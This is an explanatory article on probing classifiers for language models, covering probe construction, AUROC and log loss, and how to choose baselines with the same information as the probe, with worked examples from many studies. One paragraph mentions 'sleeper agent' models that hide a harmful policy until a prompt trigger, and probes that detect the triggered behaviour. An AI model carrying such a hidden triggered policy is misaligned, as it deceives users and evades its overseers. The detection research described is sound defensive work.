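# Fair baselines for probing classifiers: comparing a probe with predictors that have the same information

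## What a probe is and why its score needs a comparison

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal states to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, whether a sentence is true, or whether a language model's upcoming answer will be correct. The network stays fixed while they train the probe. If the probe predicts well on new cases, the states must carry information about the property.

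*Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method by Belinkov (2021), dates the first studies of this kind to 2015. Those studies examined word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language systems used to represent words. Researchers now train probes on large language models, often hoping to detect errors or hidden behaviour that the output alone would not reveal.

A predictor that doesn't use the network's internals may also do well on a probe's task, sometimes using only the length of the prompt. Such a predictor is called a baseline, and a probe's score means little until we compare it with a good baseline's score.

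### From prompt to hidden states to output

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from other positions in the text into the vector at a given position. The feed-forward part, usually abbreviated MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the existing vector and do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer l as

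hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the vector once attention has made its addition. (The formula omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation, for simplicity.) The vector hₗ at one token position is a hidden state. There are a great many of them: a 500-token prompt in a 36-layer model produces 18,000.

Models that generate text from left to right restrict attention so that each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at the tenth token therefore depends only on the first ten tokens. The last position of the prompt is a natural place to probe because it is the only one with access to the whole prompt. The probed position is the token position where a probe reads the hidden state. It determines what text the state can reflect, and therefore what text a fair baseline should receive.

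The model takes the final-layer state at the last position, rescales it, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this distribution as softmax(W_U LN(h_L)), where h_L is the state at the last layer L, LN is the rescaling, and W_U is the matrix. The model draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text, computes hidden states for the new token, and repeats the cycle.

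The logits are thus a built-in readout of the model's hidden state, with no further training needed. On a yes-or-no question, the logit margin is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. A positive margin means that the model ranks YES above NO.

### Building a probe

A study by Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, shows the whole procedure on a small scale. Di Cicco gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, and saved the 2,560-number hidden state at the final prompt token, before the model had written any code. The model then wrote its programs, and unit tests supplied the labels: 178 passes and 266 failures. What remained was to learn the link between states and labels, and for this Di Cicco used logistic regression, the usual choice. In its basic form it computes

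p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h) and b is a constant. The sigmoid function converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels, with a penalty on large weights. Di Cicco also standardised and compressed the states before fitting.

The last step is to test the probe on cases not used in training. With 2,560 numbers per state and about 355 training tasks, an unconstrained linear classifier can separate passes from failures perfectly even if the labels are shuffled, so its score on the training cases is uninformative. Di Cicco split the tasks at random 50 times, each time training on 80% and testing on the other 20%, and chose the layer using only the training portion. The average held-out AUROC (explained below) was 0.881.

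Held-out cases must also be unrelated to the training cases. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that read many states from each chain of reasoning a model writes, and states from one chain closely resemble each other. The paper splits the data by question, so no probe was tested on a state from a chain it had trained on. If individual states had been split at random, the probe could have done better on held-out states by recognising the question.

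Most researchers keep the probe linear, reasoning that a simple classifier can only read out what is already explicit in the state, whereas a powerful one might compute the answer itself. Belinkov cites Pimentel and colleagues, who argue instead that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a state holds. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A linear probe measures how easily a property can be extracted, while a complex probe comes closer to measuring whether the property is there at all.

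### Accuracy, AUROC and log loss

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. It can be high just because one class is more common than the other. On Di Cicco's tasks, a rule that always predicts failure has an accuracy of 60%. In the chain-of-thought study, the positive label applied to only 17% of the states from one model, so always predicting the negative label would be right 83% of the time. One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class. According to scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the manual of a widely used Python library, balanced accuracy falls to one half on a two-class task if a classifier has only exploited the imbalance.

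AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the problem by looking only at ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers write AUC for the same quantity. Suppose a probe scores six answers, three correct and three wrong:

| Answer | Label | Probe's score | Same scores, pushed upward |
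|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| B | correct | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| C | correct | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| D | wrong | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| E | wrong | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| F | wrong | 0.2 | 0.60 |

Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs. A outranks all three wrong answers, while B and C each outrank E and F but not D. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, which is an AUROC of 0.78. With a cut-off at 0.5, the accuracy is four out of six.

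The last column keeps the scores in the same order but moves them all above 0.5. The AUROC is still 0.78, but the accuracy drops to three out of six because the probe now classifies every answer as correct.

Log loss measures how good the scores are as probabilities. For a case with label y (1 or 0) and predicted probability p, the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. Log loss is the average over all cases, and lower is better. Confident mistakes raise it the most. The original scores have a log loss of 0.55, and the pushed-up scores in the last column have 0.75. Predicting 0.5 every time gives 0.69, so the pushed-up scores are worse as probabilities than a constant guess, even though they rank the answers as well as the original scores do.

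A model's answers can be no better than chance even when its logits help distinguish right from wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B to check 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single edit. The model answered YES to every one, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet its logit margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, although all the margins were on the YES side of the cut-off. Using the accuracy of the model's answers as the baseline would therefore have exaggerated a probe's advantage over the model's own output.

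### Is 87.8 a high score?

Belinkov puts the problem as a question. Suppose a probing experiment yields a performance of 87.8. Is that high or low?

Belinkov's notation helps show why a probe's score has no meaning by itself. The original model f maps an input x to an output, and fₗ(x) is its hidden state at layer l. The probe g maps fₗ(x) to a property z. Belinkov writes the probe's performance as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where D_O is the data used for the original model and D_P is the data used for the probe. The score therefore depends on the probe and both datasets as well as on the model under study. To interpret it, he adds a baseline, written with a bar under the f, and a skyline, or upper bound, written with a bar over the f.

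If 88% of the test cases belong to one class, always predicting that class beats a probe with 87.8% accuracy. If the classes are balanced and a word-counting classifier reaches 87%, the probe leads by less than a point. If that classifier reaches only 55%, the probe's lead is almost 33 points and needs an explanation.

Early studies compared probes with the majority class, or with classifiers trained on simpler representations such as static word embeddings. Others trained the same probe on a network with random weights, and such probes predict surprisingly well. For skylines, or upper reference points, researchers have used human performance, the best published result, and dedicated models that can learn the task from the text.

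Recent work on language models also compares probes with text classifiers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains a text classifier on the same labels as the probe. The classifier weights the words and word pairs in each question by how distinctive they are (TF-IDF) and feeds the weights to logistic regression. Variants use the question's length, the number of capitalised words, whether it mentions a year, and its subject area. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the text classifier and always guessing the most common label, and the paper reports the probe's lead over the stronger of the two.

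Even one crude feature can predict better than chance. In Di Cicco's study, predicting whether Qwen3-4B's code would pass from prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe and 0.5 for chance.

The model's own output scores are usually a harder test. Villuri and colleagues set their probe against three alternatives on the same logic task:

| Predictor | What it reads | AUROC |
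|---|---|---|
| Frozen text encoder | the text, through a separate pretrained model | 0.642 |
| Lexical overlap | shared words | 0.759 |
| Logit margin | the model's scores for YES and NO | 0.887 |
| Probe | hidden state at layer 18 | 0.964 |

The probe beats the text encoder by 0.32 but the logit margin by less than 0.08. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe reached 0.989 and the margin 0.980, so the probe added almost nothing. A paper that compared the probe only with the text encoder would have given a very different impression of it. The logit margin is the better comparison for the claim that a model contains information its output doesn't show, because the margin is part of that output.

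### Three claims a probe may support

Belinkov complains that papers describe good probe results with words such as quality, readability and usability, often without defining them. It is better to keep three claims apart:

1. The property is predictable from the hidden state.
2. The hidden state helps to predict the property beyond what cheaper signals allow.
3. The model uses the property when it produces its output.

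A good held-out score shows that the probe can predict the label from the hidden state, at least on data like the test set. To show that the hidden state helps with the prediction, we need to compare the probe with a baseline, and a weak baseline gives only weak evidence.

At the last prompt position, the hidden state is a fixed function of the prompt. It therefore cannot contain any information about the label, in the information-theoretic sense, that the prompt lacks, and an ideal reader of the prompt could match any probe. But the network can put that information into a form that a simple classifier can extract. Villuri and colleagues accordingly define what a model knows by what a linear observer can predict from its states. A probe's lead is therefore only over the particular, limited predictors it is compared with, and a better text classifier may shrink it.

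Even a strict baseline comparison cannot show that the model uses the property. Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states separated valid from spoiled conclusions almost perfectly, but the model answered YES to both. Belinkov also describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states.

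Evidence of use requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, the experimenter removes the probe's direction w from the hidden state,

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues, who developed the test, found that a property with a high probe score could often go without much harm to the model's word predictions. Giulianelli and colleagues altered states with the help of a probe for subject–verb agreement and saw the model do better on sentences that test agreement, which suggests that the model did use what that probe had found. The results differ from property to property, so each claim of use needs its own experiment. A null result is also ambiguous, as Barez and colleagues note, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

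Some applications of probes don't need evidence that the model uses the direction the probe has found. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the triggered behaviour from hidden states with an AUROC above 0.99. For an alarm of this kind, it matters much more whether a filter that reads only the prompt, trained on the same examples, would also have raised the alarm.

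## Working out what information is available at the probed state

A filter that reads only the prompt is a fair baseline for a probe on the last prompt token, because both depend on the same text. It is too weak a baseline for a probe on the last token of the answer, because that hidden state also depends on the model's answer. A researcher therefore has to work out what information the probed state could reflect before choosing a baseline.

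A predictor's information set is everything it may use: the text up to some position, any scores from the model, and any side data, such as annotators' notes. A matched baseline has the same information set as the probe, minus the hidden state. Pre-output features, such as prompt length, are available before the model generates its first output token, while post-output features, such as the text of the answer, are available only afterward.

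### Dating each feature

The procedure has three steps:

1. Write down the position and layer of the probed state.
2. List every feature a baseline might use, with the moment it first exists and the data that go into it.
3. Strike out any feature that comes later than the probed state or draws on data from outside the text before it.

Off-by-one errors are easy to make in the first step. The text a state is computed from includes the token at its own position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, so a state "at the first answer token" already reflects that token. The last state before any output is at the final prompt token, which in a chat model is often a formatting token after the user's question.

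*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives two reasons for probing at the last prompt token, besides the state's access to the whole prompt. At the final layer, the state is one linear step away from the logits for the first answer token. It also contains no generated text, whereas the state at a later token mixes information the model had before it began answering with information from the text it has generated since.

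The layer also needs to be described precisely, because "final layer" can mean the state before or after the last rescaling. In that study, the stored state for the final layer had already been rescaled, while the states for the other layers had not. A probe on the final state before rescaling was about as accurate (88.9%, against 89.4% after rescaling) but found a substantially different direction.

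A method from research on online courses is useful for the second step. In *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) predict early in a course whether a student will pass. For each group of features, they record a provenance time, which is the latest timestamp among the records used to compute it. If any provenance time falls after the cutoff, the program stops. When they cannot tell whether a field was visible by the cutoff, they leave it out or state their assumption. For a language model, token positions can replace timestamps.

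The table applies the procedure to two common probes, one on the last prompt token and one on the last answer token.

| Feature | When it first exists | Fair for a probe on the last prompt token? | Fair for a probe on the last answer token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | when the prompt is complete | yes | yes |
| Prompt length | when the prompt is complete | yes | yes |
| Entropy of the first next-token distribution | after the final layer has processed the prompt, before any output | usually (see below) | yes |
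| Answer text | at the last answer token | no | yes |
| Response length | when the model emits its end marker | no | yes |
| Mean log-probability of the answer | at the last answer token | no | yes |
| Agreement across samples | after the model has written several more answers | no | no |
| Reference answer | before the run, but outside the prompt | no | no |

Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token gets all the probability.

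Strictly speaking, the response length is known only one step after the state that the second probe reads, because the model emits its end marker after the last answer token. But identifying the last answer token requires knowing that the answer has ended, so the baseline should have the length too. The third step needs two tests because a check on timing alone would not exclude the reference answer, which usually exists before the model runs.

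### Features that are hard to place

Suppose a probe reads layer 18 of a 36-layer model at the last prompt token. The model computes the first-token logits from the output of layer 36, so they do not exist yet when the layer-18 state appears. But they do exist before the first output token, and the model has to finish that forward pass anyway to answer.

Whether the baseline for a layer-18 probe should have the model's output logits depends on the purpose of the probe. If the probe is used to decide whether the model should answer, the logits are available before that decision, and the baseline should have them. If the probe is used to stop the computation at layer 18 and skip the remaining layers, the logits don't exist yet, so the baseline should not have them. The same applies if the probe is used to support a claim about what the model has computed by layer 18.

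A "first-token" score may also depend on output. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, define first-token confidence as

φ = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy over the K = 100 most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. A score of 1 means that one token has all the probability. They take this score at the first token of the answer that carries content, skipping punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". If the model begins directly with its answer, φ is a pre-output feature. If it writes "Answer:" first, φ depends on generated text. A researcher can avoid the problem by putting the prefix in the prompt.

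Averages over the response need more attention. The mean log-probability of an answer with T tokens is

ℓ̄ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) / T

where ℓₜ is the log-probability the model gave to the t-th token. Say a probe reads the state at the fifth answer token and the answer runs to 40. If the first five tokens average −0.50 and the other 35 average −0.10, the mean for the whole response is −0.15. That figure mostly describes tokens the model had not yet written at the probed position, and it also depends on where the answer stopped.

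Answer length alone can be a good predictor of whether an answer is marked correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probability of a whole sequence is a product of numbers below one, so longer answers automatically look less certain. The paper also tests the number of tokens or characters as a score by itself. These length scores were competitive with uncertainty methods when correctness was judged by word overlap with a reference answer, partly because some overlap measures favour short answers. They came last when a language model judged correctness. Dividing the sequence's log-probability by its number of tokens, T, removes the automatic penalty on long answers, but the resulting average still includes tokens after the probed position.

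The remedy is to cut the answer at the fifth token before taking the average, because later tokens are hard to remove once they have gone into a summary. Lê and colleagues built leaky versions of their own predictor to measure how much such mistakes can inflate its score. At day 7 of the course, a random forest that used only records from the first week had an AUROC of 0.715. With later records leaking in, it reached 0.967, and later assessment records alone were enough for 0.962.

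In their case, the leak made the predictor under test look better than it was, whereas a leak into a probe's baseline makes the hidden state look less useful than it is. Information can also leak into the probe. If the probe averages hidden states over the whole response, a baseline that uses only the prompt no longer has the same information.

Agreement across samples adds a different kind of information. The researcher has the model answer the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. The probed state could not have depended on these extra answers, and each requires another generation. Gabriel and Wang sampled ten extra answers per question and used a second model to group them by meaning. Across three models and two sets of trivia questions, agreement had a mean AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.820 for φ from a single answer, so a larger information set does not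 guarantee a better score. Comparing a probe with sampling is still useful for measuring accuracy for a given amount of computation, but it cannot isolate what the hidden state adds.

Access to the reference answer is riskier. An answer is correct if it agrees with the reference, so a predictor that has both the answer and the reference can more or less compute the label.

Other side data can also reveal the label. One baseline in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes an annotator's category for each question: well known, obscure, or about events after the model's training cutoff. For predicting whether a question concerns events after the cutoff, this baseline is 100% accurate because the category contains the label, so the study excludes it from that comparison. For predicting whether the model will answer correctly, the category is a legitimate but generous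 hint about difficulty. On that task the baseline is 80.0% accurate and the probe 82.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between test folds. Clearly beating such a baseline would be strong evidence for the probe, but losing to it would prove little because the annotator may have known things that the prompt doesn't reveal.

### When the probe reads two runs

Some probes compare hidden states from two runs of the model, so the information available to them includes the second run. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, use such a probe to detect whether a document was in a model's pretraining data. They run the model with and without the document in its prompt. They reduce the change in the hidden state at each selected layer to one number, then train a classifier on these numbers and some measures of how the output changed.

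The baselines fall into three tiers according to the information they can access. The bottom tier consists of likelihood scores, such as the probability the model assigns to the document's text. The middle tier, called access-matched, has access to the same pair of runs as the main method. The top tier is trained on the full hidden-state differences and serves as an upper reference.

| Predictor | Uses both runs? | Reads hidden states? | Mean AUROC, nine models |
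|---|---|---|---|
| Best likelihood score | no | no | 0.572 |
| Changes in the output only | yes | no | 0.579 |
| Best single layer | yes | yes | 0.700 |
| Best three layers | yes | yes | 0.746 |
| Full method | yes | yes | 0.835 |

The headline gain of 0.264 is relative to the likelihood scores, so it combines the benefit of a second run with the benefit of reading hidden states. The single-layer and three-layer predictors in the access-matched tier also read hidden states, so comparing against them shows what further layers contribute. The matched baseline in the sense used here uses only changes in the output, namely the difference in meaning between the two generated texts and the shift in next-token probabilities.

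The full method leads that baseline by 0.256, almost as much as the headline gain, so the mismatch in the main comparison made little difference. A bigger concern is that the output baseline has at most six features, and none of the tiers includes a classifier trained on the words of the documents. The documents from the training data are Wikipedia text from before March 2017, and the others date from after February 2018. Mentions of years or recent events might separate the two groups quite well, and the hidden states could reflect those words too.

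### Why the text contains at least as much as the state

Because a hidden state is a fixed function of the text before it, it cannot hold information about the label that the text lacks. The data-processing inequality states this formally. Let X be the text up to the probed position, h the hidden state there, and Z the label. The mutual information I(Z; X) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Z from learning X, and the inequality is

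I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; X)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies this to BERT, a model that turns the words of a sentence into vectors. The paper assumes that no two sentences produce the same vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. It concludes that searching the vectors for syntax, as an end in itself, makes little sense because we already know the answer.

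Later work supports the assumption for models that generate text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that under standard random initialisation and training, different prompts almost surely give different states at the last token. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. Given the states at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

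A failed probe therefore shows only that this kind of probe didn't find the information, not that the information is missing. For example, the last-token state alone identifies the whole prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

The inequality also applies to the model's answer. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, the answer is a function of the prompt, so it adds no information, in Shannon's sense, to what the prompt contains. A post-output baseline can still do much better than a classifier given only the prompt, because that classifier would have to reproduce the model's computation to determine the answer.

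If the model samples its tokens at random, the answer adds information. For example, if a model gets a question right six times in ten, the best a predictor can do before the output is to give a correct answer a probability of 0.6. After the output, it can also use the sampled answer. The notes on position and layer should therefore include the decoding method.

The important quantity in a probing comparison is how much information a limited predictor can extract. Logistic regression on a hidden state can use the results of 36 layers of computation, which logistic regression on word counts cannot reproduce. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) compares such computation to decrypting a message, which creates usable information without adding any in Shannon's sense. Measures that account for how easy information is to extract need not obey the data-processing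 inequality, as *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves for one such measure.

### Four scores and the comparisons between them

An invented example shows what goes wrong when the information sets don't match. Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model's answers are correct, and tests four predictors on the same questions:

| | Baseline AUROC | Probe AUROC | Difference |
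|---|---|---|---|
| Before the output | 0.70 (prompt only) | 0.76 (last prompt token) | +0.06 |
| After the output | 0.82 (prompt and answer) | 0.85 (last answer token) | +0.03 |

Each row compares the probe, which reads the hidden state, with a matched baseline. The probe's AUROC is higher than the baseline's by 0.06 before the model answers and by 0.03 afterwards. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead adds the hidden state to the baseline's features and measures the improvement, which may differ from these figures.

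Comparing across the rows gives a much larger gap. The post-output probe beats the prompt-only baseline by 0.15, but 0.12 of that lead comes from having the answer, since the baseline improves from 0.70 to 0.82 once it can read the answer. Only the remaining 0.03 comes from reading the hidden state as well. A paper that reported only the 0.15 would seem to have found much more information in the hidden state than it had.

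The +0.15 can still be useful to a company that screens prompts with a text filter, because it is the total improvement from switching to a probe on the finished answer. The company could get most of that improvement from a classifier that reads the answer without access to hidden states.

The pre-output probe scores 0.06 below the post-output baseline, but it beats the best alternative in the table that is available when it makes its prediction, which scores 0.70. The 0.06 gap therefore doesn't show that the hidden state is useless.

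For a practitioner who can wait for the output, however, −0.06 may be the most useful number. If staff review each answer before a customer sees it, the practitioner doesn't need a prediction before the model writes. The post-output baseline is more accurate than the pre-output probe and doesn't need hidden states, so there is little reason to install that probe. The practitioner can then decide whether another 0.03 would justify a post-output probe.

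Other decisions must be made before the model answers. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) separates methods that score confidence before the answer from those that score it afterwards, because an early score can help decide whether to answer or to gather more evidence first. A system that makes these decisions can't use the post-output baseline. In that case, the −0.06 measures the accuracy lost by deciding early, which the practitioner can weigh against the computation needed to generate answers that would be thrown away.

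### A real crossed comparison

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can detect seven models' wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. The models ranged from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The probes read hidden states at five positions. Position 0 comes after the prompt and before any answer token, and positions 1 to 4 fall in the first few tokens of the response.

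The paper's two baselines use the model's output probabilities. The first, confidence, multiplies the probabilities of the generated tokens and adjusts for the response's length. The second averages the entropy over the response. The paper calls this a fair comparison because neither baseline uses hidden states. But both baselines use the complete response, while the probes use at most its beginning. At position 0, the baselines therefore have more information than the probe, as in the comparison that gave −0.06.

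Results for the four largest models are as follows:

| Model | Probe at position 0 | Probe at position 4 | Best probe, positions 0–4 | Confidence over the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

In the paper's main comparison, confidence beats the best probe in five of the seven models. Choosing the best of five positions favours the probe, so the result is fairly convincing evidence that confidence is simpler and more accurate for someone who can wait for the response. The comparison doesn't show how much the hidden state adds at any of the five positions, because no baseline is limited to the information available at that position.

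Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The abstract gives a gap of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B, but the table of results gives 0.101. The larger figure is close to the 0.158 gap at position 0. For Qwen2.5-7B, the text gives 0.087 and the table 0.081. The paper also reports that three of these models are easiest to probe at position 0, yet their best scores are well above their position-0 scores. Either a position in between scored higher, or the two sets of scores come from different layers.

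Roy and colleagues conclude that the probe is distinctively valuable because it works before any output, which they say output-based methods cannot do. This is true of their own two baselines but not of output probabilities in general, because the first next-token distribution is available at position 0. The prompt's length and wording are also available then. The paper tests none of these predictors, so its case for probing before the output rests on AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66 in the larger models, with no baseline for comparison.

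Existing results suggest that a first-token baseline would be strong. On questions from the same trivia dataset, Gabriel and Wang measured an AUROC of 0.772 for first-token confidence in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, while the position-0 probe in Roy and colleagues reached 0.630 on an instruction-tuned model of the same name and size. The scores are not directly comparable because the studies used different samples of questions and different rules for marking answers, and first-token confidence may sometimes be measured after a short prefix. But the gap is large enough to leave the probe's advantage before the output in doubt until someone runs both methods on the same questions.

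A matched version of the experiment would need three sets of baselines. The probe at position 0 should be compared with a classifier trained on the prompt and the entropy of the first next-token distribution. At position 4, the baseline should also include the response tokens generated so far and their average log-probability. Confidence over the whole response should be compared with a probe on the last response token, which the study did not include.

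## Choosing baselines for a probe read before the output

A baseline for a probe on the last prompt token may use anything in the prompt, as well as the model's first next-token distribution. The table lists seven baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest. For each baseline, the last column gives the explanation a researcher can rule out if the probe clearly beats it.

| Baseline | What it uses | Explanation that a clear win rules out |
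|---|---|---|
| Majority class | how common each label is | The score only reflects class imbalance. |
| Prompt length | a count of words or tokens | The probe only separates long prompts from short ones. |
| Category and difficulty | subject area, question type or human difficulty ratings | The probe only recognises broad groups of hard questions. |
| Bag of words (TF-IDF) | the words and word pairs in the prompt | Certain words give the label away. |
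| Sentence embedding | a vector from a separate, frozen text model | The prompt's general meaning is enough. |
| Fine-tuned language model | the whole prompt, read by a second model trained on the labels | A second model could learn the label from the prompt. |
| First-token entropy | the model's first next-token distribution | The model's uncertainty about its first token already shows the signal. |

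It is safer to run several baselines and compare the probe with the best, because a simple baseline may do better than a more complex one. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, eight simple features of the prompt, such as its length and the number of digits, predicted with 83.0% accuracy whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer obscure questions correctly. TF-IDF reached 75.2% and the probe 80.5%, although with only 153 questions these differences are uncertain. A probe that beats every text classifier may still do worse than first-token entropy, which, like the probe, uses information from the model under study.

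### Class balance, length and difficulty

Always guessing the more common label is an essential baseline for accuracy. In the same study, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B separated refusals from wrong answers with 95.8% accuracy, but the model refused so often that always predicting a refusal would have been 91.9% accurate. This baseline is uninformative for AUROC, because any constant guess scores 0.5.

Prompt length is almost as cheap to test, and it sometimes beats the probe. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on states from the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve mathematics and coding problems. Their baselines were a word count and a TF-IDF classifier, both fitted to the same labels. For mathematics, the label describes either one greedy answer or the majority vote of five sampled answers. The AUROCs were:

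| Model | Answer | Probe | TF-IDF | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | greedy | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | vote | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | greedy | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | vote | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | greedy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | vote | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | vote | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
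| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | vote | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | vote | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe beats the better baseline in eight of the nine settings, by 0.06 to 0.20. In the remaining setting, a word count predicts better than a linear probe on the hidden state. A small neural network trained on the same states reached 0.75 there, so the linear probe had missed some information, but the network beat the word count by only 0.02. Each figure is an average over three benchmarks, one of which has only 30 test problems, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

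The baselines also change the interpretation of the GPT-OSS results. As the model reasons for longer, the probe's AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.64, and Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to read from the hidden state. But TF-IDF's AUROC also falls, from 0.68 to 0.58, so the probe's lead shrinks only from 0.10 to 0.06. Most of the decline affects both predictors, which suggests that success became harder to predict from anything available before the output.

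Even coarse categories can carry a lot of information. In the confabulation study, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the well-known questions, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about events after its training cutoff, so the three-way label alone predicts correctness fairly well.

Human difficulty ratings are a finer-grained baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues used ratings estimated from students' results on a set of school competition problems. The probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success better than these ratings did at every reasoning setting, so its predictions reflected more than how hard students find the problems.

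### Text classifiers and misleading words

A TF-IDF baseline can use any word that correlates with the label, such as a year or a topic name. It can be strong. On coding problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.86 for one of Lugoloobi and colleagues' models, while no probe exceeded 0.91. But it treats paraphrases with no words in common as unrelated. A sentence embedding places texts with similar meanings close together, so it is usually harder to beat.

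Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared embeddings with correctness probes on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues had tried a similar probe on older proprietary models in 2022, but released no code. The newer probe is very simple. It takes the mean hidden state for questions the model answered correctly, μ₁, and the mean for the rest, μ₀, and scores a new state h by its position along the line between them:

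w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint of the two means. The embedding baseline is a logistic regression on a 3,072-number vector that an OpenAI model computes from the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained both predictors on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, then tested them on new trivia questions and on five other sets.

| Test questions | Models for which the probe wins | Probe's AUROC minus the embedding's |
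|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 1 of 6 | −0.055 to +0.067 |
| Birth years of notable people | 6 of 6 | +0.057 to +0.125 |
| Countries of cities | 6 of 6 | +0.069 to +0.216 |
| Olympic medals | 5 of 6 | −0.036 to +0.202 |
| Simple arithmetic | 6 of 6 | +0.289 to +0.510 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 2 of 6 | −0.074 to +0.020 |

On trivia, the embedding scores about 0.05 higher than the probe for every model except the largest. So for those models, knowing which earlier questions the model got right, and what they were about, was more useful than its hidden state, at least with such a simple probe. A logistic regression on the same states might have closed the gap.

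Both predictors were trained on trivia alone, so the other rows measure how well they transfer to new kinds of question. The probe transfers better to most of them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues go further and conclude that the hidden state contains a signal that the question's surface meaning lacks. The arithmetic results are weak evidence for this. The embedding classifier's AUROC on arithmetic ranged from 0.337 to 0.528 and was below chance for five of the six models, but a classifier trained on trivia had no opportunity to learn which sums are hard. Measuring what the hidden state adds on arithmetic would require training the embedding classifier on arithmetic problems too.

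The study's other baseline was the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. This mostly worked poorly, but for Llama 3.3 70B it reached 0.913 on arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for the probe. According to the paper's text, the probe beats the best baseline on arithmetic by 28 to 39 points, but in its results table the probe ranges from 8 points behind to 35 ahead. The study has no baseline that uses the first next-token distribution.

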